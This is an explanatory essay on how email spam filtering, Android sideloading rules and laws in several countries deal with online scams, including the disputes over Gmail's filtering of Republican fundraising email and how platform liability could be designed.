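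Google's tools help small senders least. Postmaster Tools, the dashboard where senders check their standing with Gmail, assesses every sender's spam rate. But Google warns that the dashboard may leave out data on days when a domain sends little mail, to protect users' privacy. If a choir emails 200 Gmail users about a concert and one of them reports the message as spam, the choir's rate for the day is 0.5%, above Google's 0.3% limit, and the choir may not be able to see the figure. A shop that sends 100,000 emails can get 299 spam reports and stay below the limit. Google may well discount rates based on so few messages, but the choir has no way to know.

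### Republican email in the spam folder

The longest dispute over wrongly filtered mail is about American political fundraising. The Republican National Committee (2025) gives its strongest evidence in an appeal brief against Google. From February 2022, the share of its emails reaching Gmail inboxes fell from over 90% to almost nothing on certain days near the end of each month, when donations peak. The committee says that it emailed only people who had signed up and recently shown interest, that its complaint rate was very low, and that no other large email service treated its mail this way. The drops stopped after it sued in October 2022, although it says it had changed nothing important.

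Volume might explain part of the pattern if the committee sent more email at the end of the month and Gmail reacted to the surge. But the committee says it sent even more before that November's election without any further trouble, according to the court's summary quoted in Goldman's *Ninth Circuit Deletes RNC's Lawsuit Over Gmail's Spam Filter* (2026). MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive RNC Suit Against Google Over Spam Filters* reports that Google told the court one algorithm sorts both parties' mail, but a single algorithm could still send far more of one party's mail to spam.

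Nobody established the cause, because the courts dismissed the case without testing the evidence. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at that stage, a judge assumes the claimant's account is true and asks whether it describes a breach of the law. The trial judge, Daniel Calabretta, at one point called the claims "pure speculation", according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Google just made it easier for campaigns to send you fundraising emails* (2026). By July 2024 he accepted that the committee had plausibly alleged bad faith, but still found that it had no valid claim under any of the California laws it relied on.

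In January the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeal court, upheld the dismissal in *Republican National Committee v. Google Inc* (2026). The three judges reasoned that filtering is a service Google provides to its users, and that the committee was not one of them. They also thought that a duty of care towards senders could deter useful spam filtering. Bloomberg Law's *Google's Win in RNC's Spam Email Case Upheld by 9th Cir* (2026) reported that the court had ruled Google was not a "common carrier", a business that must serve everyone alike, as a railway must. The judges were more cautious, calling email "an imperfect fit" for common-carrier law and finding that the claim would fail even if that law applied.

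Goldman, a law professor who welcomed the outcome, points out that every spam filter is "biased" because its purpose is to discriminate between messages. TechFreedom, a think tank that backed Google in the case, argued that Gmail could not work properly if any disgruntled sender could take a filtering decision to court. They have a point, because scammers could sue too. But under the ruling, honest senders harmed by a mistaken block struggle to challenge it because they are not the provider's customers.

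### The same email with a different link

The dispute resumed in the summer of 2025 over links to WinRed, a Republican donation platform. According to Townhall, a conservative news site, the Republican consulting firm Targeted Victory sent pairs of emails that were identical except for the donation link. The emails linking to WinRed went to spam with a warning, while those linking to ActBlue, the Democratic equivalent, reached the inbox.

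On 28 August the FTC's chairman warned the head of Google's parent company that filtering one party's messages for political ends could be an unfair or deceptive practice, because people expect to hear from the candidates they support (Ferguson 2025, *Potential FTC Act Violations Related to Partisan Administration of Gmail*). Google replied that it applies the same signals, such as users' spam reports, to every sender (Brodkin 2025, *FTC claims Gmail filtering Republican emails threatens "American freedoms"*).

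The security journalist Krebs (2025) reported a non-political explanation. The Estonian company Koli-Lõks runs spam traps, which are unused email addresses that nobody has signed up for anything. A sender who hits many of them has probably bought or harvested a list. In the last week of July 2025, WinRed emails hit the company's traps nearly four times as often as ActBlue emails. SURBL, which maintains a widely used blocklist, told Krebs that its own traps showed the same pattern.

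Both findings can be right. The paired emails indicate that the WinRed link triggered Gmail's warning, and the spam traps suggest that this was because some of the many campaigns using WinRed had sent to bad lists. A candidate who wrote only to willing subscribers could therefore get the same warning. Email providers cannot easily avoid this kind of mistake, because domains are among the few things that scammers find hard to vary. In September 2025 Google stopped using the blocklist behind the warnings (Barrabi, 2025, *Google scraps Gmail 'blacklist' that labeled GOP fundraiser emails 'dangerous'*).

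### Measuring a filter's bias

The most careful measurement of political bias predates both disputes. For *A Peek into the Political Biases in Email Spam Filtering Algorithms*, Iqbal, Khan and colleagues (2022) opened 102 accounts on Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo, subscribed them to the campaigns of 236 presidential, Senate and House candidates, and collected 318,108 emails between July and November 2020. In the 66 accounts where they left the mail untouched, Gmail marked 67.6% of Republican emails and 8.2% of Democratic ones as spam. Outlook marked 75.4% of Republican emails and 95.8% of Democratic ones, and Yahoo's spam rate was 14.2 percentage points higher for Democratic emails.

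The researchers then checked whether differences in the emails themselves explained the gap. They paired Republican emails with Democratic ones of similar length, readability and number of links, and separately paired them by topic. Gmail's gap stayed above 40 points in every comparison.

The pairing did not account for the sender's complaint record or how it had collected its addresses, both of which providers weigh heavily. The gap would look the same if Republican campaigns wrote to more people who did not want to hear from them. Iqbal and colleagues suggest something similar, that the filters may have learned from voters who marked some campaigns' emails as spam. They saw no reason to think the companies had meant to influence voters, but urged the companies to audit their filters. The study came from computer scientists at North Carolina State University, though Krebs describes it as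 debunked and the work of political consultants. Its results for Outlook and Yahoo fit poorly with the theory that technology companies favour Democrats.

In 12 other accounts, four on each service, the researchers moved every campaign email out of the spam folder every five days. After five rounds, Gmail was filtering only 5.34% of Republican emails and no Democratic ones. Just reading the emails made almost no difference. A Gmail user who wanted the mail could therefore get it, but only by moving it out of the spam folder.

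More recent figures are less solid. The campaign group Inbox.GOP examined more than 12,000 emails over 90 days and said that 64% of Democratic emails and 46% of Republican emails reached the inbox, Townhall reported in March 2026. Two academics, Cameron Ellis and Lars Powell, estimated that filtering cost Republican candidates $117 million in 2025, according to *Email spam filters cost GOP fundraisers estimated $117M in donations last year* (Barrabi, 2026). They found 142,126 fewer first-time donations than normal on WinRed across two periods.

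That is about $823 for each missing donation, which is a lot for a first gift in response to an email, so the estimate may include what the same people would have given later. In the second period, from 30 June to 15 September, first-time donations fell 75% across Gmail, Outlook and Yahoo together. A shared blocklist or a change in how Republican campaigns sent their mail would produce that pattern, but bias at one company would not.

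### An exception for campaigns

Google responded with a separate Verified Sender Program for political committees, which opened on 8 September 2026, eight weeks before the midterm elections. Committees have to prove their identity, authenticate their mail and keep their spam rate under 0.3%, averaged over 14 days. The Philadelphia Inquirer reported that they can then more easily bypass the spam filter. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* disputes this, because Google's documentation doesn't promise a place in the main inbox or an end to filtering. A committee that exceeds the limit risks a seven-day suspension or permanent removal.

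Verification should make it harder for a fraudster to pose as a campaign, but some Democrats fear it will help "scam PACs", political committees that spend little of what they raise on campaigns. An identity check won't stop these committees, because they are who they claim to be. Kenneth Pennington, a Democratic fundraiser, told The New York Times, in an article reprinted by The Philadelphia Inquirer, that Google had created "a VIP lane for campaigns". State and local campaigns can use it but charities can't, according to NGP VAN, a company that sells campaign software. Google made its exception for senders with political influence, who are not necessarily the ones its filters treat worst.

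Apple faced a similar complaint about texts. In July 2025 the National Republican Senatorial Committee, which raises money for Senate candidates, warned that the separate list for unknown senders in iOS 26 could cost Republicans $500 million. The committee had an interest in a high figure, and the feature treats all unknown senders alike, regardless of party. Still, a neutral rule can hurt some senders much more than others. A campaign that texts strangers to ask for money will lose more than a dentist whose patients have saved the number.

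### Apps from outside the store

Android has always let people install apps from websites and rival stores (sideloading). In August 2025 Google announced that certified Android phones, which come with Google's own apps, would normally install an app only if its developer had verified their identity with Google. Developers must give a legal name, address, email address and phone number, and sometimes an identity document. They also pay $25, register the unique name of each app and prove that they hold the key that signs it. Google compared the identity check to an airport checking a traveller's ID, which is separate from screening their bags.

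Google scheduled the rule to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in other countries from 2027.

The argument for the rule is that it makes repeat fraud slower and more expensive, and better writing cannot offset that. A gang whose malicious app gets caught can sign the same software with a new key and send it out again, but the rule would also require a new verified identity each time. Google says it found over 50 times more malware from sideloaded sources on the internet than among apps on its own store. This ratio does not show how many people lost money, or how much of that malware Google's Play Protect scanner would have stopped anyway. The amount Play Protect would have stopped matters more, because it already blocks many sideloaded apps that ask for sensitive permissions.

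F-Droid, a volunteer-run store for free and open-source apps, said in September 2025 that the rule would end the project. F-Droid builds many of its apps from public source code. It says it cannot force the apps' developers to register with Google, and that registering the apps itself would mean taking control of other people's software. It also argues that published source code lets anyone check what an app does, that an identity check does not, and that Google's own store has carried malware. Civil-liberties groups add that some developers need anonymity. A developer of a tool for dissidents would have to give their real name to Google, which governments can compel to reveal it.

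Google has made concessions that let students and hobbyists share apps with a small number of devices without paying or showing identity documents. In March 2026 it also described a way for people who accept the risk to install unverified apps. They turn on the phone's developer settings, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. Restarting cuts off a caller, and a day is long enough to expose most invented emergencies, but an investment scammer who has already spent weeks on a victim can wait another day. People can still install unverified apps from a computer with Android Debug Bridge, a developer tool that scammers in Singapore were already misusing in 2025.

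These concessions answer the objection that Google is banning independent software, but they help F-Droid less. Someone who has heard of a useful free app will often give up when told to change developer settings and come back tomorrow. The wait has to be annoying to work against scammers, but the annoyance also drives users away from honest stores.

### Does European law weaken scam controls?

The European Union's Digital Markets Act pushes in the other direction. It obliges the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers, to allow rival apps and app stores and to let outside developers use the same phone features as the gatekeepers' own products. ACT, a trade group for app developers, argues that this weakens the controls that stop scams because deeper access gives criminals new ways in. It adds that gatekeepers may hesitate to remove a malicious app or send out an urgent update for fear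 of breaking the law.

ACT (2026) calls itself a grassroots organisation in a US court brief, but Bloomberg reported in 2022 that more than half of its funding came from Apple, which has fought the Act. ACT does not name a scam that succeeded because of the law.

ACT also wrongly describes the access that the law requires as "unchecked". Article 6 lets gatekeepers take measures to stop outside apps and stores from endangering the integrity of the phone or its operating system, provided the measures are strictly necessary, proportionate and justified. A similar exception covers access to the phone's features. Apple still checks iPhone apps in the EU before they can run, even if they come from another store.

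These exceptions suit malware better than fraud. A fake trading app that only displays invented profits doesn't damage the phone, so a gatekeeper might struggle to justify blocking it as a threat to the phone's integrity. The Act separately allows settings that help users protect their own security against outside apps, but these can't be on by default, so they have the same weakness as Google's optional call analysis. The gap ACT has found in the law is much narrower than it describes, because the rules on outside apps would not prevent a phone from warning its owner about a suspicious call or text.

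### Reading messages to protect their owner

To recognise a scam in a conversation, software has to read or listen to what everyone in it says, including people who never agreed to this. On-device detection largely resolves this privacy concern, because the content normally stays on the phone and only the owner sees the warning. Google's cloud-based Enhanced Protection resolves it less fully, because its safeguards stop individual employees, but not necessarily Google as a whole, from accessing the content.

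Critics also ask who decides what the software looks for. When Google demonstrated its call analysis in May 2024, Meredith Whittaker, the president of the encrypted messaging service Signal, called it "incredibly dangerous" and argued that it was a short step from detecting scams to detecting conversations about abortion or whistleblowing. In *Bugs in Our Pockets* (2021), a group of leading security researchers had already opposed software that scans content on people's own devices. They argued that once it is on every phone, governments will press to widen the list of things it searches for, and that owners can't easily find out what is on the list.

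Those researchers were writing mainly about systems that report what they find to someone else. In 2021 Apple planned such a system to check photos for known images of child sexual abuse before people uploaded them to its cloud, but dropped it the next year after an outcry. A scam warning goes only to the phone's owner, who can ignore it. This difference is important, but an update could remove it, since software that recognises a kind of conversation and alerts the owner could also alert someone else.

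Governments can obtain such changes quickly. In 2025, Singapore gave Apple and Google six days to change how their messaging services handle senders' names. That order concerned impersonation and did not require scanning the contents of messages. An order to report certain conversations would meet far more resistance from both the companies and the public. Still, critics reasonably worry that such an order would be much easier to carry out on phones that already analyse conversations.

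Keeping the analysis off until the owner turns it on, as Google does for calls, respects privacy best but protects the fewest people. Texts are a harder case because Google analyses them by default, and a stranger who texts an Android user gets no notice like the beep that callers hear.

### Appeals, error rates and audits

A right of appeal would help senders who know that something has gone wrong. Senders get an error message when Gmail rejects an email, but no notice when an email is wrongly sent to the spam folder. Appeals would work only if providers told senders where their mail went, and scammers would then use the notices to test new versions of a scam. Providers could limit the notices to domains with a clean history, but this would leave out newcomers, who need them most. In the EU, the Digital Services Act lets app developers challenge their removal from a store and then take the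 dispute to an outside body, but these rights do not extend to email.

Nobody outside Google can tell how much honest mail Gmail misfiles. Publishing error rates would fix that, but a single overall rate could hide poor treatment of small senders. If small servers send 0.1% of all honest mail and the filter wrongly hides 5% of their mail, their losses add only 0.005 percentage points to the overall rate. Separate rates for small senders, new domains and political campaigns would expose the problem. To calculate them, the provider would need people to check a random sample of filtered mail, with the recipients' consent, because users rarely retrieve honest mail that they never see.

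An outside audit could settle disputes that appeals and averages can't. Iqbal and colleagues wrote that the ideal test would have candidates from both parties send the same emails, but they had no way to arrange that. An auditor inside Google could come close by rerunning stored emails through the filter, changing the sender's name but keeping the complaint record the same. If Google kept the records, the auditor could also look up why Gmail hid the Republican National Committee's emails at the end of each month in 2022, a question the courts never reached in more than three years of litigation.

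The main complaint in the Washington Examiner opinion piece *Gmail just nuked 142,000 campaign donations. They call it spam* is about power, and it would still hold if an audit cleared Google, as one might well do. A few companies decide whose political messages arrive, and senders have little leverage over them. An honest sender whom Gmail has misjudged can't move its subscribers to another provider.

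## Who is responsible when a scam gets through

When someone sends money in response to a scam email, the email provider usually pays nothing. The fifth premise of the choke-point argument is that operating-system and email providers will stop scams anyway, or that governments can make them.

In April 2026 the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA), an ombudsman for financial services, ordered Bendigo and Adelaide Bank to refund A$475,000 to customers who had been scammed, according to Mallesons' *Countdown to the SPF* (2026). The customers, who ran their own pension fund, had received emailed payment instructions for an investment from a scammer. The instructions showed one bank's logo but gave an account at another. The customers took them to a branch of Bendigo, their own bank, which sent the money. AFCA held Bendigo responsible because checking the code that identifies the receiving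 bank would have exposed the mismatch. AFCA had no power over the company that delivered the email.

The result was probably fair, since Bendigo's staff could have looked up the code in seconds, while a mail filter would have had to spot a wrong account number in a plausible document. In a bulk parcel scam, the email provider is better placed to catch the fraud, because it may see the same link arrive thousands of times while the bank sees one small card payment.

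### The least-cost avoider

Legal economists call the party that can prevent a harm most cheaply the least-cost avoider. Some would make that party liable, because it will then prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to pay for. *Foundations for Platform Liability* (Spier and Van Loo, 2025) applies the idea to online platforms.

In theory the scammer is the least-cost avoider, because not running a scam costs nothing. But courts often can't identify scammers, reach them abroad or collect money from them. The argument for holding the platform liable instead is that it can prevent the loss cheaply but does not bear it, so it will do too little unless the law makes it pay.

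Spier and Van Loo base the first step on automation. Screening every user was impractical in the 1990s, but Facebook now disables over a billion accounts a year, mostly automatically. In email, the step holds for bulk scams, which providers already block in enormous numbers. It is much weaker for ten well-written emails from a new domain, because a filter strict enough to catch them would also hide a lot of legitimate mail.

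Spier and Van Loo add that courts should base a platform's liability on what it is able to do, not on what it already does. American courts got this wrong in the 1990s. In 1991 a court excused CompuServe, an early online service, from liability for a defamatory post because it did not edit its forums. Four years later another court held its competitor Prodigy liable because it did moderate its message boards. Together, the rulings made it safest for a company to filter nothing.

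On the second step, Spier and Van Loo distinguish two kinds of victim. Some are bystanders, such as a celebrity whose face appears in a deepfake on a site the celebrity never uses. The case for liability is strongest for bystanders because the platform has no commercial reason to protect them. Others are the platform's own users, who may leave if it is dangerous. Most victims of scam emails and texts are users, so the case for liability is harder to make for them.

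Spier and Van Loo still think the incentive to protect users is too weak, mainly because users can't tell how safe a platform is. A company also gains most from pleasing customers who are about to leave, who may not be the people most at risk. In Singapore, elderly victims lost an average of S$42,347 in the first half of 2026, more than any other age group, according to the Singapore Police Force. If older people are also slower to change phones or email addresses, competition does little to protect them.

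Hua and Spier (2025), in *Holding Platforms Liable*, reach similar conclusions with a formal model. If wrongdoers could pay for all the harm they cause, platform liability would be unnecessary. If they can't, liability gives the platform more reason to audit them and block the harmful ones. The best level of liability depends partly on whether users must agree to an interaction and whether anyone can observe the platform's effort. Nobody agrees to receive a phishing email, and outsiders cannot observe how hard a provider tries to stop it.

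### Losing users or earning from scammers

Google and Apple have some commercial reason to stop scams, since scams annoy their users. Google compares its protections with the iPhone's in its advertising, so it evidently believes that safety attracts customers. But the penalty for failure is mild, because phone owners rarely switch operating systems, and changing an email address means telling everyone who has the old one.

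Scammers pay platforms to run their advertisements, but they don't pay Gmail to deliver their emails. In November 2025 Reuters reported that, according to internal documents, Meta had projected in late 2024 that about 10% of that year's revenue, or $16 billion, would come from advertisements for scams and banned goods. Meta banned advertisers only when its systems estimated at least a 95% chance of fraud, and charged higher prices to those it suspected but didn't ban. Higher prices deter some scammers, but Meta earns more from those who still advertise.

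The documents also showed that in early 2025 the team vetting suspicious advertisers could not take steps costing more than 0.15% of Meta's revenue. Meta replied that the documents gave a selective view, that the 10% was a rough estimate that included many legitimate advertisements, and that the 0.15% was not a hard limit. Even if the true share were much smaller than 10%, Meta would have a reason to delay that an email provider lacks.

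Under pressure, Meta made Facebook advertisers upload identity documents after scam numbers grew, and e-commerce scams on Facebook Marketplace fell by about 55% between June and November 2024, according to Stomp's *Meta facing fine of up to $1m as S'pore police issue first* (2025). Even so, Marketplace came last in Singapore's safety ratings for shopping platforms four years running.

Incentives to stop scams differ more between lines of business than between companies. Google runs Gmail, where scams erode users' goodwill, but it also runs one of the world's largest advertising businesses. A rule that covered advertising but not email could therefore still apply to Google where its incentive to stop scams is weakest.

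### How much to make them pay

A platform that must pay for all the harm it lets through may remove content that does more good than harm. Spier and Van Loo show this with an example. Let H be the harm that some content does to others, B the benefit its users get, and R the revenue the platform earns from it. Removing the content is worthwhile only if H is greater than B + R. Suppose H is 40, B is 15 and R is 30. The content is worth keeping, since B + R is 45, but a platform that must pay all 40 will remove it to avoid losing 10. If it pays H − B, or 25, it keeps the content. If R were only 10, the same damages would lead it to remove the content, which would then be the right choice.

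A known scam benefits nobody but the scammer, so full damages would cause no such problem. But an email provider has to act on probabilities. Suppose, with invented figures, that each scam email delivered costs its recipient $1 on average, because one in a thousand loses $1,000. Suppose also that hiding an honest email costs the sender and recipient 50 cents between them. If s is the probability that an email is a scam, hiding it does more good than harm when

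s × 1 > (1 − s) × 0.5

which means when s is above 33%. A provider without liability bears only a little of either cost. Say it loses 5 cents in goodwill for each scam it delivers and 10 cents for each honest email it hides. It will then hide an email only if s is above 67%, which lets too many scams through. If it must bear the whole dollar for each scam, it will hide anything above 9%, including many emails that are probably honest.

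In this example the provider chooses the right threshold if it bears 20 cents of each dollar lost to scams, because it then bears a fifth of both the scam losses and the losses from hiding honest mail. Full liability for scams would make sense only if honest senders could also claim for the mail the provider hides, and the Ninth Circuit refused to allow that in the Republican National Committee's case.

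Spier and Van Loo suggest several ways to limit overblocking. One is to reduce the damages, as in the example. Another is a negligence rule, under which the platform pays only if its precautions fell short of a reasonable standard. Strict liability, under which the platform pays regardless of its precautions, is simpler because no court has to examine the filter. But it would bring many more claims, and Spier and Van Loo think it suits only unusually dangerous activities. Negligence fits scams better, though a court would need to know what miss rate is reasonable, and providers do not publish comparable figures.

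Lawsuits also work poorly for small losses. Victims in American injury cases typically receive less than half of what defendants pay, and the rest goes to legal costs. The median loss in Australian scam reports was A$400 in 2025, according to Mallesons. Few people will hire a lawyer for that, so Spier and Van Loo would rely on class actions, regulators or damages above the actual loss.

Spier and Van Loo find mixed evidence for the common objection that liability discourages innovation. In one study of American manufacturers, research spending rose with liability risk when the risk was low or moderate and fell when it was high. In another, states that capped damages for pain and suffering had fewer new medical device patents. These studies concern physical products, but they weaken the claim that any liability would stop companies developing better filters.

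### What a platform cannot see

Bauer, Dugo and Pandya argue the opposite in *Shared Liability*, a paper for the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank. They were responding to a European Parliament draft that would have made online platforms and electronic communications providers share the cost of payment fraud. In EU law, electronic communications providers include email services.

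Their main argument is that these companies do not see or control payments. A bank knows the amount, the payee and the customer's usual behaviour, and can stop the transfer. An email provider may know that a message looks odd but not whether anyone acted on it. This is true, but a bank sees what looks like an ordinary transfer and none of the messages that led to it. The draft would also have made platforms liable only if they failed to remove fraudulent content after a payment company told them about it, so they would not have had to watch payments.

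That condition answers the argument about payments but also limits what the liability could achieve. By the time a bank reports a phishing email, the first victim has paid. The provider can still delete copies from other mailboxes, which helps against a bulk campaign but not against an email written for one person. Bauer and colleagues make a stronger point about who sends the notices. Banks could demand the removal of content before anyone had established that a customer's claim was valid, and would have a financial motive to do so.

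Bauer and colleagues also predict moral hazard, meaning that people take less care when someone else bears the cost. Suppose a bank can spend £6 on a check that saves £10 in refunds. The check is worthwhile if the bank pays the refunds itself, but not if it expects to recover half from a platform, because it then saves only £5. The platform, which previously had nothing at stake, now stands to lose £5. Fraud falls only if the platform's added prevention outweighs the bank's reduced prevention, and Bauer and colleagues do not measure either.

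Lawmakers can reduce the problem by making each company pay only if it broke its own duties. A bank that has taken the required steps then owes nothing, whatever the platform did, so it still has a strong reason to take them.

Customers may also become careless if they expect refunds. This seems unlikely in an impersonation scam, where victims think they are protecting their money. It is more plausible with investments that promise absurdly high returns, because someone who half suspects a scam might take the chance if they expect the bank to cover the loss.

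Finally, Bauer and colleagues warn that small firms would struggle with the legal risk and some would leave the market. Exempting firms below a minimum size solves much of this. Australia's draft rules covered a digital service only if it had at least 500,000 monthly users there, or if its corporate group earned at least A$100 million in Australia or A$1 billion worldwide.

### Britain and the European Union

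Since October 2024, Britain has required payment companies to refund most people whom scammers trick into making a bank transfer, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving companies split the cost equally, and they can refuse a refund if the customer was grossly negligent. Google, Apple and Microsoft pay nothing under this scheme, even if the scam arrived through their software.

Refunds also weaken the market's pressure on platforms. Once a bank covers the loss, the customer has less reason to choose a safer email provider, and the bank that bears the loss is not the provider's customer. In Spier and Van Loo's terms, the bank is a bystander, so the argument for platform liability is stronger where banks refund victims.

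The UK's Online Safety Act of 2023 requires social networks, chat services and search engines to guard against illegal content, including fraud. Ofcom, the regulator, can fine them up to 10% of worldwide revenue. The Act exempts email-only services and those that carry only SMS and MMS texts, but internet chat services such as iMessage fit neither exemption. Phone operating systems are neither chat services nor search engines, so a weak scam warning in Android does not breach any duty under the Act.

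The EU has taken up the idea of making platforms repay banks. In November 2025, negotiators from the Parliament and member states provisionally agreed on a Payment Services Regulation under which banks must refund customers deceived by a scammer posing as the bank. An online platform must then compensate the bank if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and did not remove it. This keeps the notice condition from the draft that Bauer and colleagues opposed. But the rule leaves out private email, because in EU law an "online platform" spreads content to the public. Companies get a long transition period before the regulation applies.

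The EU's Digital Services Act has a similar gap, because its rules for platforms don't cover Apple's, Google's and Microsoft's email services. In September 2025 the European Commission used the Act to ask the three companies how they deal with financial scams. The questions covered fake apps in Apple's and Google's stores and fake results in Google's and Microsoft's search engines.

### Australia leaves email out

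Australia has the most ambitious liability scheme. The Scams Prevention Framework requires banks, telephone companies and digital platforms to take reasonable steps to prevent, detect and disrupt scams. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin (2026), penalties can reach A$50 million per breach, and victims can sue for damages. The government named the sectors in May 2026. Companies had to join the complaints scheme run by the Australian Financial Complaints Authority (AFCA) by September, and most duties begin on 31 March 2027. In October, *ASIC moves to update AFCA oversight ahead of scams framework* (Martin, 2026) reported that AFCA was preparing to hear complaints from that month.

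"Digital platforms" here means social media, instant messaging and internet search. The Australian Treasury's *Explanatory Statement* (2025) to the draft specified that instant messaging was "not intended to include emails". The final version kept the same sector descriptions, according to HSF Kramer's *Stage 1 of the Scams Prevention Framework* (2026). Google therefore has duties for its search engine but none for Gmail. A chat service as large as iMessage should qualify unless Apple can show that it is incidental to another service, which is how the Treasury classified the chat function in a dating app.

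The omission affects how companies divide a loss. In June the government proposed that if several regulated companies broke their duties, they should share the liability equally, with adjustments only in exceptional cases. The guidelines would ignore the role of any company outside the scheme. If a victim lost A$30,000 after seeing a fraudulent advertisement on a social network, and both the network and the victim's bank were at fault, each would pay A$15,000. If the same scam had started with an email, the bank would pay all A$30,000, however badly the email provider had filtered it. If the bank had taken reasonable steps in the email case, the victim would bear the loss.

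The government also proposed automatic refunds for verified losses under A$3,000. That would spare companies and victims a long investigation and cover more than half of reported scams, since the median loss is A$400.

Regulators can already punish companies under older laws, but so far banks have received the heavier penalties. In June 2026 a federal court ordered HSBC to pay A$35 million over weak fraud controls and slow handling of customers' reports. A month earlier SpinTel, a telephone company, paid A$59,400 after scammers exploited its systems to obtain customers' one-time codes.

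### Singapore's codes of practice

Singapore decides separately who refunds victims and who must act against scams. Its Shared Responsibility Framework, in force since December 2024, makes banks and telephone companies responsible for certain phishing losses if they neglected specific duties. The framework doesn't cover online platforms, but police can give them direct orders, as they did to Apple and Google in 2025, and can set standing rules for them.

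On 17 August 2026 the police issued three such sets of rules, called codes of practice, for messaging services, social media and online shops. All the platforms covered must comply by 31 January 2027, according to Abu Hassan's *Singapore Enhances Safeguards Against Online Scams, Compliance By End-Jan 2027* (2026).

The Singapore Police Force's *Code of Practice for Online Messaging and Conferencing Services* (2026) is unusually specific. It requires services to act on users' scam reports within 24 hours and to obtain a user's consent before a stranger can add them to a group. Services must also verify advertisers against government records, and only licensed firms may advertise financial products. The consent and advertising rules target fake investment communities on WhatsApp, which recruit victims through advertisements and group invitations. Other provisions turn the 2025 orders on display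 names into lasting rules, and the police can choose which names and pictures an unknown sender may show.

The code defines a messaging service as one that lets users communicate by text, voice or images, which would seem to include email. But it binds only services that the police designate. Marketing-Interactive's *Singapore tightens scam rules for social media, messaging and eCommerce platforms* (2026) lists Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, WhatsApp and Telegram. Singapore could therefore bring Gmail under the code without passing a new law, which Australia could not do under its definition.

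The government proposed a maximum penalty of S$10 million for breaking a code, the same as Parliament has since set for disobeying an order. If Meta's own projection of $16 billion a year from scams and banned goods is roughly right, that fine would have little effect on the company, because it equals about four hours of that income. Singapore could presumably impose it more than once, but the police's power to keep issuing new orders is probably the greater threat.

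It is too early to judge the new codes, and the evidence for the 2024 codes is thin. In the first half of 2026, scam cases fell by 14.1% on designated services and by 14.4% overall, so the designated services did no better than the rest. The police nonetheless cite the 14.1% fall as a sign that such safeguards matter. The new messaging code will require annual reports with figures on accounts removed and user complaints handled. Its suggested metrics do not include legitimate accounts blocked by mistake, so companies could look better by removing more accounts.

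### Immunity in the United States and New Zealand

Congress responded to the Prodigy ruling in 1996 with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which prevents courts from treating an online service as the publisher of what its users write. It also protects companies that block objectionable material in good faith. Together they removed the penalty for filtering and most of the penalty for failing to filter. The International Center for Law & Economics' *Who Moderates the Moderators* notes that American law sometimes holds intermediaries liable when they are the least-cost avoiders, so this near-complete immunity departs from the usual rules.

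US federal law makes banks refund most electronic transfers that a customer did not authorise, but generally not transfers that a scammer tricked the customer into making. The victim therefore usually bears the loss, and neither the bank nor the email provider saves much by preventing it.

New Zealand has chosen only the part of the American approach that encourages blocking. *New protections to help online platforms disrupt scams* (MBIE, November 2025), from the country's business ministry, announced a "safe harbour", a defence against civil claims for platforms and telephone companies that act in good faith to take down suspected scams. The ministry said conditions would prevent them from disrupting legitimate businesses. In the earlier example, the safe harbour would reduce what a company loses by hiding an honest message, so the company would block more, but the safe harbour wouldn't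 make it pay for the scams it missed.

Few of the laws that impose duties or costs reach the products at the centre of the choke-point argument.

| Law | Email | Phone makers' chat services | Operating systems | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK bank refunds | No | No | No | In force since October 2024 |
| UK Online Safety Act | Exempt | Internet chat yes, SMS exempt | No | Duties on illegal content in force since March 2025 |
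| EU Payment Services Regulation | No | No | Probably app stores only | Agreed provisionally in November 2025, not yet applicable |
| EU Digital Services Act | Not under the platform rules | Not under the platform rules | App stores only | In force |
| Australia's framework | No | Probably | No | Most duties start on 31 March 2027 |
| Singapore's codes | Only if police designate the service | Only if designated, but police orders already apply | No | Compliance due by 31 January 2027 |

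The omissions have reasonable grounds. Email is private correspondence, anyone can run a mail server, and the large providers already filter email heavily without a law requiring it. Scams on social media also cost victims more in several countries. But the omissions mean that governments have mostly not tried to make operating-system and email providers act as choke points. Apart from Singapore's orders, the fifth premise depends on what those companies choose to do.

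### What the companies do unforced

Operating-system and email providers do a good deal voluntarily. No government required Google to set rules for bulk email, build scam detection into Android or offer banks a way to verify their calls. A group of online service companies also made joint commitments in the *Industry Accord Against Online Scams & Fraud* (2026), which Google distributes. They promised to look for scams, enforce rules against them, verify users in proportion to the risk, share information with each other and the police, and give users a clear way to report fraud.

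The accord is voluntary and contains no targets, deadlines, audits or penalties. Each company acts in line with its own policies and "where actionable signals are present", so it would be hard to show that any signatory had broken it. The accord is useful mainly because it encourages companies to share information, for instance through the Global Signal Exchange, a shared database of scam indicators. A company that knows a web address is fraudulent can help the others block it before their own users report it.

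The accord's signatories also want "Good Samaritan" protection from liability when they act against scams in good faith, much as New Zealand proposed. They want payment services to face tougher checks than communication services. Bauer and colleagues report that banks, in turn, support sharing liability with platforms.

Google has also sued scammers. In November 2025 it filed a case against 25 unnamed people behind Lighthouse, a service that rented out ready-made fake websites for parcel and road-toll scams. Google said the service had harmed more than a million people in over 120 countries. It sued under racketeering, trademark and computer fraud laws, and said within days that Lighthouse had shut down. Google sued the makers of Darcula, a similar kit, that December, and a phishing operation in June 2026.

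The Lighthouse case shows why Google might act without a duty to do so. Over a hundred of the kit's templates displayed Google's branding on fake sign-in pages, so the scams harmed its reputation as well as its users. The defendants are anonymous, probably in China and unlikely to pay any judgment, but Google can win a court order and use it to persuade hosting companies and domain registrars to cut them off. Microsoft's action against Tycoon2FA suggests that this approach can cripple one service without reducing phishing much overall.
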